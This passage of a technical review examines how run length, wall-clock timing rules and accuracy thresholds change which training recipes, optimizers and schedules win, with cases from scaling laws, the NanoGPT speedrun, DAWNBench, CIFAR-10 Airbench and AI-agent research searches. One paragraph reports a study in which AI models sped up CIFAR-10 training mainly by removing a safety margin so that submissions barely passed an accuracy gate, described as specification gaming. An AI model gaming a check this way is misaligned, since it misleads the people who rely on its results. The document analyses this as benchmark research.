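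Some schedules reduce the problem. Warmup-stable-decay holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, so a researcher can save the model at several points and run a short decay from each. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese and English language model whose developers chose this schedule because their token budget might change during the project. In their tests over 500,000 steps, warmup-stable-decay with a long decay gave a lower loss than cosine.

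Meterez and colleagues trained without a decay phase. They held the learning rate constant, or lowered it roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, and averaged the weights over recent steps, which damps the bouncing much as decay does. A single run of each type stayed close to the separately tuned cosine runs over the whole range. They had picked these runs knowing the full curves, but settings chosen at 4 times the Chinchilla ratio also did well at every longer budget and fell behind only at 1 times the ratio. A constant rate doesn't remove all dependence on length, because the best peak rate may still change with the number of tokens.

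AI agents that search for recipes in short runs can end up with schedules that suit only those runs. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite a small language-model training program to reach a set quality with less time, data or updates. Each attempt had ten minutes of training. Chen and colleagues then retrained six of the winning programs for an hour beside the original. They report when the original overtook four of the six, which was between 42 and 51 minutes. After an hour the original had the best score, 0.930 bits per byte, against 0.937 to 0.977 for the six. One program's learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, and another's reached its minimum after about 27.

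### The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

Badly fitted schedules also contributed to a disagreement about how big a language model should be. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size for a computing budget $C$ grows as $C^{0.88}$, or $C^{0.73}$ after a correction for batch size. This work influenced the size of GPT-3. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, estimated the exponent at 0.5. With ten times the computation, the best model would be 7.6 times as large if the exponent is 0.88. If it is 0.5, the best model would be 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much data.

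Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by not fitting the learning-rate decay to each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by approximating the original set-up, which gave an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, and correcting it in steps:

- Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71.
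- Shortening the warmup lowered it to 0.60.
- Fitting the decay to each run lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's constants for each model size brought it to 0.50, with no decay at all.

The warmup had lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models that was close to the length of the whole run, or longer, so they needed extra training to get past it. This made the best model size look too small at low budgets, so it seemed to grow very fast with the budget.

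So the decay Hoffmann and colleagues suspected explains little of the gap. It lowered the loss substantially but barely changed which model size was best at a given budget. A schedule that doesn't fit the run changes the winner only if it hurts one candidate more than another, as the long warmup did.

### Optimizer rankings at different lengths

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* to find out how run length, batch size and model size change the ranking of optimizers. AdEMAMix, a version of AdamW with a second, slower running average of the gradients, did best overall.

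On a model with 124 million parameters and small batches of 16,000 tokens, six optimizers beat AdamW after one billion tokens, led by D-Muon, a form of Muon that applies weight decay to all the weights. On longer runs, AdEMAMix came first and AdamW second. With 720 million parameters, Soap beat AdamW on runs up to about the Chinchilla length of 14.4 billion tokens, but AdamW was ahead on the longest runs, at nearly 50 billion. Sophia also beat AdamW on the shortest runs at this size but fell well behind on longer ones. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that Muon led on short runs and Soap or Kron on long ones.

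The best weight decay for AdamW also depended on run length. A value of 0.5 beat the usual 0.1 at every length except the longest, so a researcher who chose the value from short runs would put AdamW at a disadvantage in a long comparison.

Batch size had a large effect on sign-based optimizers such as Lion and Signum, because small batches give noisy gradients and noise can flip a gradient's sign. These optimizers improved greatly when Semenov and colleagues made the batches eight times larger without changing the total number of tokens. So did MARS, which modifies AdamW to reduce gradient noise. With batches of 262,000 tokens, MARS came second only to AdEMAMix. At 720 million parameters and a million tokens per batch, MARS stayed near the top, but Lion and Signum did poorly despite the large batches.

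The ranking hardly changed between models with 124 and 210 million parameters, and it was similar for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

Tuning may explain some of the reversals with run length. Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimizer at one length near the Chinchilla ratio and kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned the 124-million-parameter models for a run eight times as long, Soap and D-Muon came closer to AdEMAMix, and doubling the length again left the order unchanged. AdamW beat Soap at 720 million parameters in runs about three times as long as the tuning runs, so outdated settings could have contributed to that result.

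The learning-rate schedule can also affect the ranking. Cosine worked best for AdamW and most other optimizers, while Muon usually did better with warmup-stable-decay. Using the better schedule generally saved less than 5% of the computation, but a difference that small could still put AdamW behind a variant designed to work without a schedule.

MARS beat Muon in the large optimizer study by Semenov and colleagues but lost to it in the one by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main cause, arguing that noise reduction is most useful with small batches, which Semenov and colleagues used in their most heavily tuned experiments. But Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with small batches and improved with larger ones. Wen and colleagues also point to tuning, which seems a more likely explanation. For models of 520 million parameters, they mostly used learning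 rates of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the other study's largest experiments, and they tuned a separate rate for the embedding layers when using Muon.

### Two minutes, ten minutes and an hour

Run length matters even more when researchers screen recipes in runs of a few minutes. In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) trained small language models on a single GPU, giving each of five settings a low and a high value. The study tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that the average effect of each setting could still be estimated. The table shows the change in score, in bits per byte, when a setting went from its low to its high value. Positive numbers mean the high value was worse.

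| Setting (low → high) | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (262,144 → 524,288 tokens) | +0.1847 | +0.0818 | +0.0346 |
| Depth (6 → 8 layers) | +0.1112 | +0.0568 | +0.0180 |
| Width per layer of depth (48 → 72) | +0.1109 | +0.0441 | +0.0059 |
| Learning rate for weight matrices (0.03 → 0.05) | −0.0597 | −0.0165 | −0.0045 |
| Share of the run spent on decay (0.25 → 0.50) | +0.0448 | +0.0054 | −0.0013 |

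When the training budget rose from two to ten minutes, the penalty for large batches fell by about four-fifths and the penalty for wide models almost disappeared. Doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates that fit into a given time, which is a serious loss when there are few updates. Larger models also complete fewer steps in the same time. The effect of the decay share was indistinguishable from zero at five and ten minutes. The two-minute figures come from one seed, while the others average five seeds per condition.

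Chavarro Polania then ran a few of the recipes for an hour. The best recipe in the ten-minute screen, with six layers and 39.8 million parameters, had scored 1.089. A recipe with eight layers, an intermediate width and 50.3 million parameters had scored 1.096. After an hour the larger model was ahead, at 0.975 to 0.984.

The order at ten minutes is less certain than the order at an hour, because models of intermediate width were already slightly ahead in another set of ten-minute runs. Chavarro Polania also cautions that the larger model may have won because of its size, which would make the result weak support for the study's staged search method. However, the shrinking size penalties would lead us to expect an advantage from size in longer runs.

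### Twelve hours on The Well

The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, from sound waves in a maze to merging neutron stars. Researchers use it to train models that predict the next state of a physical system. Its creators, Ohana and colleagues, published baseline results for four architectures in 2024. They did little or no tuning, stopped each run after 12 hours, and presented the results as examples of what a small amount of computation could achieve. Later papers still treated the results as serious baselines.

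*Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues, 2026) measured how much light tuning would change these results. Two of the four architectures are neural operators, which learn to turn one function into another, such as the pressure across a region now into the pressure a moment later. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) splits its input into waves of different frequencies, applies learned weights to the lowest frequencies and converts the result back. TFNO, a variant, stores those weights in compressed form.

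Pincha and colleagues tuned only the TFNO. They varied seven hyperparameters by hand and tried tens of configurations per dataset, using the same software library and 12-hour limit per run as the original work. Their models received only the current state of the system, while the published baselines had received up to four consecutive states. They measured error as the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true values, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1.0.

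The tuned TFNO beat both published neural operators on 15 of 17 tasks. The published errors ranged from 0.9 to more than 75 times the tuned model's. The largest gain was on a simulation of two fluids of different densities mixing, where the tuned model's error was 0.133. All four published baselines had errors above 10 on this task, far worse than predicting the average. The two tasks where the tuned model did not improve on the published results, though it came close, were three-dimensional astrophysics simulations.

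These gains come from tuning, since the time limit per run was the same, but the limit also affected the results. In 7 of the 17 selected runs, the error was still falling when the 12 hours ran out. The other ten stopped because their error was no longer improving. Pincha and colleagues don't count these as fully trained either, since they had chosen the schedules and stopping rules to suit 12 hours. The runs completed between 4 and 596 epochs, or passes through the training data. Epochs are an uneven measure, because the datasets range from 6.9 gigabytes to 5.1 terabytes and one pass can involve very different numbers of updates. Still, 12 hours took some tasks much further through training than others.

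For one of the unfinished tasks, sound waves in a maze, they repeated the search with a limit of 36 hours.

| | 12-hour limit | 36-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies kept | 64 | 128 |
| Channel width | 32 | 48 |
| Rank of the compressed weights (1.00 means almost no compression) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Batch size | 32 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
| Completed epochs | 17 | 38 |
| Error | 0.0229 | 0.0049 |

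The longer limit led to a larger model with a lower learning rate, and the error was 4.7 times lower. A model like this would probably have lost the 12-hour search because it learns too slowly. Both the training time and the settings changed, so the improvement doesn't show what 24 more hours would have done for the original configuration. The new learning rate, 0.0008, is not among those listed for the 12-hour search, so the range of settings also changed. The error was still falling after 36 hours.

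The extra time also moved the TFNO from behind the best published baseline on this task, a convolutional network, to ahead of it. When the TFNO trained for 12 hours, the convolutional network's error was about 0.7 times the TFNO's. When the TFNO trained for 36 hours, its error was roughly a third of the convolutional network's. This doesn't show that the TFNO is the better architecture, because the convolutional network had only 12 hours of training and little tuning.

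Pincha and colleagues trained each selected configuration with only one seed, so chance could explain the ratios close to 1, though it is very unlikely to explain a ratio of 75. They did not retrain the published baselines, and they tested the longer limit on only one task. They measured the error of a single prediction step, which may not reflect how well a model predicts many steps ahead. They advise against using their numbers as new baselines, and recommend that papers describe such scores as the error after at most 12 hours under a stated search procedure.

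### Many short runs or a few long ones

Longer runs also allow fewer attempts when total computation is fixed. Chen and colleagues gave an AI research system 20 GPU-hours and divided them in four ways. The system had to find the smallest model that scored below 2.0 bits per byte, a very loose threshold.

| Training time per candidate | Candidates | Parameters of the smallest model | Bits per byte |
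|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 123,272 | 1.986 |
| 40 minutes | 30 | 3,194,960 | 1.202 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11,542,672 | 1.061 |
| 100 minutes | 12 | 7,864,464 | 1.152 |

The shortest runs produced by far the smallest model, which only just met the requirement. Chen and colleagues warn that the table shows neither the best way to divide a budget nor a causal effect of run length. Each division had only one search, and the four searches differed in the number of candidates, the programs they explored and the quality they reached, as well as in training time.

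The number of attempts probably mattered more than the training time here. A model with 123,272 parameters that passes after 20 minutes would very likely also pass after 80 minutes, given a suitable schedule. The searches with longer runs most likely produced bigger models because they had only 12 to 30 attempts at shrinking the program. If the goal had been the lowest bits per byte, the 80-minute search would have won and the 20-minute search would have come last.

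## What changes when the budget is counted in wall-clock time?

Under a limit like the 12 hours in the tests on The Well, a recipe gets more training steps if its code runs faster. The clock therefore scores the recipe together with its software and hardware. If all steps take equally long, then

$$\text{training time} = \text{number of steps} \times \text{time per step}$$

Suppose a new optimizer reaches the target loss in 20% fewer steps than the baseline, but each step takes 30% longer. Its training time is $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$ times the baseline's, or 4% longer. If more efficient code then cuts the overhead to 10%, the ratio falls to $0.8 \times 1.1 = 0.88$, and the new optimizer takes 12% less time than the baseline, although it computes the same updates as before. The break-even overhead is 25%, because $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$.

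According to the project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes in October 2024 by distributing Muon's extra computation. Upgrading PyTorch, the library that runs the training, then reduced it to 12.0 minutes. The notes list Muon's overhead as less than 2%. Faster Muon code also mattered in AlgoPerf.

The benefit of a faster training step can depend on the length of the run. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) studies looped language models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Computing gradients through four passes instead of eight makes each update faster, which leaves time for more updates. Four passes with extra updates gave the better result on a small budget, but eight passes did better on a large one because the extra updates had become less valuable. Using four passes on the large budget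 raised the test loss by 0.0034 with one seed and 0.0022 with another.

### Steps, tokens, operations or seconds

| Unit | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | More progress per update | The cost of each update, including the size of the batch |
| Tokens | Learning more from the same amount of text | The computation spent on each token |
| Arithmetic operations | Less calculation for the same result | Memory access, communication between GPUs, and how well the work runs in parallel |
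| Seconds | A shorter wait, whether from better mathematics or better code | The price of the hardware, and any work done before the timer starts |

Two methods of choosing training examples show that recipes with the same step count can take very different amounts of time. Selective backprop computes the loss on a large batch and trains mostly on the examples with high losses. RHO loss uses a second model to find examples that the model being trained gets wrong but could still learn. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found in *No Train No Gain* that, for the same number of updates, selective backprop took about 1.7 times as long as ordinary training and RHO loss about 5.3 times as long.

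Counting arithmetic operations would include most of that extra work, but two recipes with the same count can still take very different amounts of time. A GPU often waits for data to arrive from memory, and a calculation that has to handle one item at a time leaves most of the processor idle.

The main argument for a wall-clock budget is that users rent GPUs by the hour, so an optimizer that saves steps is no use to them if it finishes later. Time also means the same thing for every recipe, even if an entrant changes the batch size or the architecture.

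The hardware that gets the most done in a fixed time may not get the most done for a fixed cost. The developers of SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on cloud machines, give approximate rental prices of $2 an hour for an H100 and $2.30 for the newer H200. In their tests, the H200 completed about 8% more steps in the same time, but it costs about 15% more, so the H100 completed more steps per dollar.

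Other units make sense for other questions. Someone with a limited supply of text may count tokens and accept more computation on each one. A researcher who wants to know whether an optimizer's updates are better, regardless of how efficiently they are implemented, can hold the model constant and count steps. The NanoGPT speedrun now has a track that fixes the data and the model architecture. The AI company Prime Intellect has used this track to test AI agents on optimizer search.

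### The NanoChat-D12 experiment

Ning and colleagues gave their AI agents a 12-layer language model from Andrej Karpathy's NanoChat. Each run could train for at most 90 minutes on eight H100s. The score was CORE, an average over 22 language and reasoning tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* gives GPT-2's score as 0.2565.

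The unmodified recipe scored 0.1618 in one calibration run. The agents then submitted 200 trials, and five of them improved on the best score so far. The table combines the third and fourth of these improvements.

| Change | CORE | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.1618 | |
| Full attention in all 12 layers | 0.1695 | 0.0077 |
| More training tokens | 0.2029 | 0.0334 |
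| Still more tokens and a change of schedule | 0.2241 | 0.0212 |
| A learned bias for each token in the vocabulary | 0.2244 | 0.0003 |

Attention layers let each token use information from earlier ones. The starting recipe repeated a pattern of three short-range layers, which used only recent tokens, and one long-range layer, which also used tokens further back. Short-range attention needs fewer arithmetic operations in principle, but on this system it ran through a slow general-purpose routine, while the long-range layers used Flash SDPA, a fast routine that reduces traffic to and from the GPU's memory. An agent noticed the difference and made every layer long-range.

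The first gain, 0.0077, may have come from the longer context that most layers now had, or from chance. It probably did not come from the saved time, because the agents only later used that time for more tokens. The larger gains came when the agents raised the target ratio of training tokens to parameters from 12 to 100 and then to 130, checking that each run still fitted into 90 minutes.

Ning and colleagues do not report how long the starting recipe took, but the ratios of tokens to parameters allow a rough estimate. The final recipe trained on about 10.8 times as many tokens (130/12) and finished within 90 minutes. At the same speed, training on 12 tokens per parameter would take at most 8.3 minutes. The starting recipe would therefore have filled the 90 minutes only if the old attention pattern had made training at least 10.8 times slower. That seems unlikely, and people commonly use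 12-layer NanoChat models for experiments of about five minutes. A passage in the appendix seems to assign the three ratios to different stages of training, which would invalidate the estimate, but it also describes a sequence of trials that each raised the ratio.

If most of the 90 minutes was unused, the starting recipe could also have trained on many more tokens without any change to its attention. The experiment didn't include a run of the old attention pattern with enough tokens to fill the time limit, which would have separated the benefit of faster code from the benefit of training for longer. The 38.7% gain of the recipe that agents fitted to the 90-minute limit is therefore measured against a recipe that nobody had fitted to it.

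The gain would probably differ on other systems. The speed advantage of full attention depends on software as well as the GPU. The NanoGPT speedrun also uses H100s, and its record recipes include short-range attention with FlashAttention 3, a routine that computes it efficiently. Replacing the short-range layers might save no time there. The extra tokens should help on any machine that can process them within the limit, but on a machine one-fifth as fast, 90 minutes would allow only about 26 tokens per parameter, and much of the gain would disappear.

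Ning and colleagues also report only one run of the starting recipe and no repeated runs of the final one. A gain of 0.0626 is probably too large to be luck, but the last improvement of 0.0003 could easily be.

### Five-minute experiments in autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, sets a much shorter limit. An AI agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the edit if the validation bits per byte fall. The agent cannot change the file that prepares the data and computes the score. The five minutes exclude start-up and compilation, which translates the training code into instructions for the GPU.

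According to Karpathy's project notes, every run takes equally long on the same machine so that results remain comparable when the agent changes the model size, batch size or architecture. The search finds a good recipe for that machine. The drawback, also given in the notes, is that results from different computing platforms are not comparable.

SkyPilot's developers gave an agent 13 H100s and three H200s. The agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. It also detected that identical programs scored about 0.005 lower on the H200s. A step took about 263 milliseconds on an H200 and 283 on an H100, so five minutes allowed roughly 1,140 steps on the H200 and 1,060 on the H100. The two GPUs have the same arithmetic capacity, but the H200 has faster memory.

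A difference of 0.005 is large compared with the search's later gains. Widening the model lowered the score by 0.004, from 0.981 to 0.977, and further tuning lowered it to 0.975. SkyPilot notes that the 0.975 came from an H200. If the 0.977 came from an H100, the faster chip could account for the entire 0.002 gain from further tuning.

The choice of GPU also affected the ranking of recipes. On the H100s, letting the learning rate fall to 3% of its peak sometimes beat stopping at 5%, but on the H200s it always lost. SkyPilot suggests that a model trained for more steps benefits from a higher learning rate near the end. The wins on the H100s may have been chance, but it was still reasonable for the agent to begin screening ideas on H100s and retesting the best two or three on H200s.

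#### Did the improvements hold in longer runs?

There is some evidence that improvements found on a small model carry over to a larger one. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a larger model, they cut its training time by 11%. The search had started from a 12-layer model, according to freeCodeCamp, a programming education site. The 11% is the reduction in the time needed to match GPT-2's CORE score on the NanoChat leaderboard, where runs took roughly two to three hours on eight H100s.

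This is a better test than another five-minute run because the recipe had to work on a larger model, over a longer run and by a different measure of quality. But it doesn't cleanly test the public five-minute design, because 700 five-minute experiments would take 58 hours on one GPU, so Karpathy must have run some in parallel or made them shorter. The 11% total also doesn't show how much each of the 20 changes contributed, and it comes from one type of GPU.

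In the retraining experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the original program eventually overtook at least four of the six programs that agents had optimized in ten-minute runs. This is compatible with the earlier result, since some changes help mainly because time is short. SkyPilot's agent, for instance, halved the batch size to fit in more updates and rejected deeper models because they completed too few steps. When training a 26-layer NanoChat model for almost three hours, the developers instead doubled the batch size and set a faster record. A better setting for an optimizer's internal averages is more likely to still help in longer runs, but it also needs to be tested there.

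### What the timer includes

Rules about what to time can matter as much as a new idea when records differ by seconds. The 21st record in the NanoGPT speedrun has three official times. It was first timed at 2.933 minutes, in January 2025. Within a week the organizers changed the timing rules and measured it again, at 2.997 minutes. In May they measured it with the latest version of PyTorch and got 3.014 minutes.

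According to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms, the first increase, just under four seconds, came from two rule changes. Previously, the first ten training steps were untimed so that the GPU code could warm up. Now the warmup uses dummy data and every real step is timed, which adds 0.85 seconds. The organizers also banned a compiler setting that searches for faster GPU code. Without it, the run takes about three seconds longer.

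The banned setting had also added about 25 minutes of compilation before the timer started. It saved three seconds per run, so someone who compiled only once would need about 500 runs to recover that time. A user who trains a model once would be much better off without the setting, yet it improved the record under the old rules. Compilation remains untimed. According to the notes, a later record with a timed run of 2 minutes and 20 seconds needs around seven minutes of compilation on the first run.

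The three times for record 21 span 4.9 seconds, while records 22, 23 and 24 together improved on the last of those times by only 2.9 seconds. Comparing the times without knowing the rules also gives the wrong order. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, looks slower than the original time for record 21 but is 1.4 seconds faster than the May measurement. Record 21 under the new rules looks slightly slower than record 20, which took 2.992 minutes under the old rules.

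### Reference system time

Many researchers cannot run every experiment on the same machine. They may share a computing cluster with several types of GPU, and even one machine can vary in speed because of background processes or changes in the processor's clock rate. Kaddour and colleagues proposed reference system time (RST) to make such runs comparable. The researcher chooses a reference machine with stated software, measures each recipe's average time per step there over 1,000 steps, and calculates

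$$\text{RST} = \text{steps completed on any machine} \times \text{time per step on the reference machine}$$

Suppose the baseline from the start of this section takes 0.5 seconds per step on the reference machine. A six-hour budget then allows 43,200 steps, however long they take on the machine that runs them. The new optimizer needs only 34,560 steps to reach the same loss, but if each step takes 30% longer than the baseline's, the budget allows only about 33,200. If better code reduces the overhead to 10%, the budget allows about 39,300 steps, which is enough.

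RST removes random variation in timing, but the result still depends on hardware and software. In the NanoChat experiment, a reference machine with the slow attention routine would have made short-range attention look slow everywhere. If the time per step changes during training, as it does when a model grows, the researcher also has to measure each stage separately. A time measured on one GPU excludes the communication time that training on eight would require.

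When the budget is counted in wall-clock time, the learning-rate schedule must be too. Suppose a baseline and a new method both plan for 10,000 steps, but the new method's steps take 20% less time. When the new method finishes, the baseline is at step 8,000. With a cosine schedule, the baseline's learning rate is still about 10% of its peak, so a comparison at that point may show a speedup only because the baseline hasn't finished its decay. Kaddour and colleagues found this error in several of the papers they examined, and in their own experiments they decayed the learning rate according to reference system time (RST).

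They used RST to test six methods that were supposed to make training more efficient: selective backprop, RHO loss, the optimizers Lion and Sophia, layer dropping (which randomly skips layers during training) and layer stacking. Layer stacking trains a shallow model first, then copies its layers to make a deeper one and continues training, so the early steps take less compute. They tuned every method and gave each one 6, 12 or 24 hours of RST on a single GPU. The table shows results for T5-Base, an older language model from Google, on a test of following written instructions. The score measures overlap with the correct answers, and each figure is an average over three seeds.

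| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking won clearly at six hours and narrowly at twelve, but the baseline was ahead at 24. Fast early steps help most when there is little time. On BERT, another older language model, layer stacking had the highest average on one group of language tests after 24 hours, at 79.4 to the baseline's 78.3. But the baseline varied by 1.1 points between seeds, and Kaddour and colleagues concluded that none of the six methods improved on its test results at that budget. The models were small, at about 120 million parameters for BERT, so the results are weak evidence of how these methods work on large ones.

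The extra time these methods take was not the main reason for their poor results. Kaddour and colleagues repeated a 12-hour BERT experiment without counting the time selective backprop and RHO loss spent choosing examples. RHO loss then reached a validation loss of 2.19, slightly lower than the baseline's 2.21, but did slightly worse on the language tests. Selective backprop had a higher validation loss, 2.23, and about the same test score as the baseline. Sophia also showed no speedup when the time for its extra calculations was not counted. Better code could have reduced the extra time for all three methods, but in these tests that would not have made them clearly better than the baseline.

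## How does an accuracy threshold decide which fast recipe counts?

A benchmark that ranks recipes by training time also has to set a minimum accuracy, called the accuracy gate, because otherwise a recipe could win by stopping training early. If $T(r)$ is a recipe's training time, $Q(r)$ its mean accuracy and $q$ the gate, the winner is the recipe with the smallest $T(r)$ among those with $Q(r) \ge q$.

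An accuracy threshold rules out recipes that gain speed by sacrificing too much quality. While working on a NanoGPT speedrun record, djdumpling tried an hourglass-shaped version of some layers. The model trained 15% faster, but its final loss was 0.04 nats over the limit, so the change couldn't be used for the record.

A recipe that narrowly misses the threshold fails, and accuracy above the threshold earns no credit. Entrants therefore have good reason to trade spare accuracy for speed, usually by training for fewer epochs. Jordan built the 94% CIFAR-10 recipe this way. The starting version needed 45 epochs and 18.3 seconds on an A100. Each improvement allowed a shorter run at the same accuracy, and the final version needs only 9.9 epochs and 3.83 seconds. Its average accuracy is 94.01%. The fastest 96% recipe listed in Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench* averages 96.00%.

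The threshold applies only to accuracy as the harness measures it. Jordan's recipes classify six shifted or mirrored copies of each test image and average the results, which the rules allow. The recipe that reaches 94% this way gets 93.2% when it classifies only the original image.

An entrant can also gain speed by removing a safety margin that someone else added. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to speed up CIFAR-10 training under a 94% accuracy gate. The harness scored each submission on only 4 to 16 runs, and Jordan's recipe sometimes failed by chance, so Fulcrum lengthened the recipe's schedule to 10.5 epochs. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, started from this version and cut the schedule to between 9.0 and 9.75 epochs in every attempt. Those cuts produced most of their roughly 23% speedup.

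### Moving the target

Take again the two hypothetical recipes with losses of $3.0 + t^{-0.5}$ for A and $2.9 + 1.4\,t^{-0.5}$ for B after $t$ units of training. Solving for the time at which each reaches a target loss $q$ gives

$$t_A = \frac{1}{(q-3.0)^2} \qquad\qquad t_B = \left(\frac{1.4}{q-2.9}\right)^2$$

| Target loss | Time for A | Time for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 4.0 | 5.4 | A |
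| 3.28 | 12.8 | 13.6 | A |
| 3.22 | 20.7 | 19.1 | B |
| 3.05 | 400 | 87 | B |
| 3.00 | never | 196 | B |

The curves cross at a loss of 3.25, so A wins at any easier target and B at any harder one.

Jordan's experiments with Cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, provide a real case. The table shows the 94% recipe's accuracy with and without Cutout, each averaged over 400 runs.

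| Epochs | Without Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.02% | 92.81% |
| 20 | 94.65% | 94.17% |
| 40 | 94.82% | 94.90% |
| 80 | 94.87% | 95.24% |

With a 94% target, the version without Cutout wins easily because it passes after 10 epochs. With a 95% target, only the Cutout version passes after 80 epochs. A wider network is another way to reach 95%, and Jordan's did so in 15 epochs. Relaxing the targets in AlgoPerf also moved Muon from sixth place to first.

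Learning curves flatten, so measurement error matters more when the accuracy target is demanding. Suppose the measured accuracy is off by 0.04 points, a typical error for an average of ten runs. Without Cutout, going from 10 to 20 epochs adds 0.63 points, so that error is equivalent to about 4% more training. Going from 40 to 80 epochs adds only 0.05 points, so the same error is equivalent to about 80% more training, and luck would largely determine how recipes rank at a target on this flat part of the curve.

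### DAWNBench

Researchers at Stanford introduced DAWNBench in November 2017. According to Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, it was the first competition with many entrants to measure the time taken to reach a target accuracy. Earlier benchmarks had mostly measured how fast a system processed data, which is a poor guide to how good the trained model will be.

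The organizers set each target at or near the best accuracy of the time. An entry had to reach 94% on CIFAR-10, or 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. By April 2018 entrants could train an ImageNet model to the target in under 30 minutes, and they later cut that to under three minutes.

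In *DAWNBench*, the paper that introduced the competition, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different batch sizes and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Training with batches of 256 images was 1.9 times faster than with batches of 32, but it reached 93.38% accuracy instead of about 93.8%. The larger batch size would probably win at a threshold of 93.3%, and the smaller at 93.7%. Neither reached the competition's 94% target.

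Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) compared ImageNet recipes at accuracy targets from 90% to 93%. Some recipes used schedules designed to reach 91% or 92% as fast as possible, which could prevent them from ever reaching a higher accuracy. The group therefore recommended setting a high threshold if the aim is a high-quality model.

Targets for later benchmarks often came from earlier work. Jordan chose 94% because DAWNBench had used it and Karpathy had reported human accuracy of 94% on the same images. The NanoGPT speedrun's target loss of 3.28 is the loss that Karpathy's GPT-2 reproduction reached after 45 minutes of training, according to the notes in the Modded-NanoGPT repository.

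#### Did the fast recipes hold up?

Coleman and colleagues reran seven of the top ImageNet entries, usually five times each. Five entries reached the accuracy target every time. The other two came from fast.ai, a research and teaching group, and trained on small images first and larger ones later. One reached it in four of five runs, and the other in three.

Coleman and colleagues also tested whether entrants had fitted their recipes too closely to the official validation images. They collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr and had people check the labels. A pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, scored 92.2% on them. Six fast entries scored between 91.3% and 92.6%, five of them below the ResNet-50. Coleman and colleagues concluded that the fast models generalized nearly as well. That seems fair, but with so few photographs each score has a standard error of about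 half a point, so the test could easily miss a small loss of accuracy.

Stanford DAWN also adapted one fast model to three new tasks by retraining only its last layer. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on cats and dogs and on butterflies, but 1.87% worse on 200 bird species, the hardest task. A fast model that meets an ImageNet accuracy threshold may therefore still perform worse on other tasks.

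Stanford DAWN stopped accepting entries in March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that also checks how quickly entries converge.

### The CIFAR-10 Airbench96 experiment

Ning and colleagues gave their AI agents the 96% recipe and asked them to make it faster. A trial counted only if its mean accuracy over ten seeds was at least 96%. Each seed ran in a fresh Python process, so that compiled code left over from an earlier run could not shorten the time.

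The agents submitted 97 trials, and 81 missed the accuracy threshold. Four set a new best valid time. The most informative failure was trial 60, which was fast enough to lead but fell 0.044 points short of the threshold. An agent then changed only the warmup, so the learning rate peaked after 5% of the run instead of 10%. This version, trial 70, passed and became the final recipe.

| Run | Time | Mean accuracy | Result |
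|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe, calibration run | 26.3560 s | At least 96% | Baseline |
| Trial 60 | 25.1650 s | 95.956% | Failed |
| Trial 70 | 25.1464 s | 96.008% | Won, 4.59% faster than the baseline |

The final recipe differs from the starting one in four ways. It skips most of the validation checks during training, trains for 42 epochs instead of 45, uses a higher peak learning rate, and has the shorter warmup.

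The original program tested the network after every epoch only to log the score, since the harness checked the final accuracy separately. Removing these tests saves time without lowering accuracy, but it doesn't improve the training method. Ning and colleagues don't report how much of the 1.21-second gain came from removing them, so we don't know how much came from better training.

The calibration run also affected the measured speedup. The final recipe was 4.59% faster than that run, but it would look 7.9% faster if compared with Jordan's published time of 27.300 seconds for the same starting code, which was measured under a different protocol. The change of protocol would account for 0.94 seconds of that 2.15-second difference.

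### Would the winner pass again?

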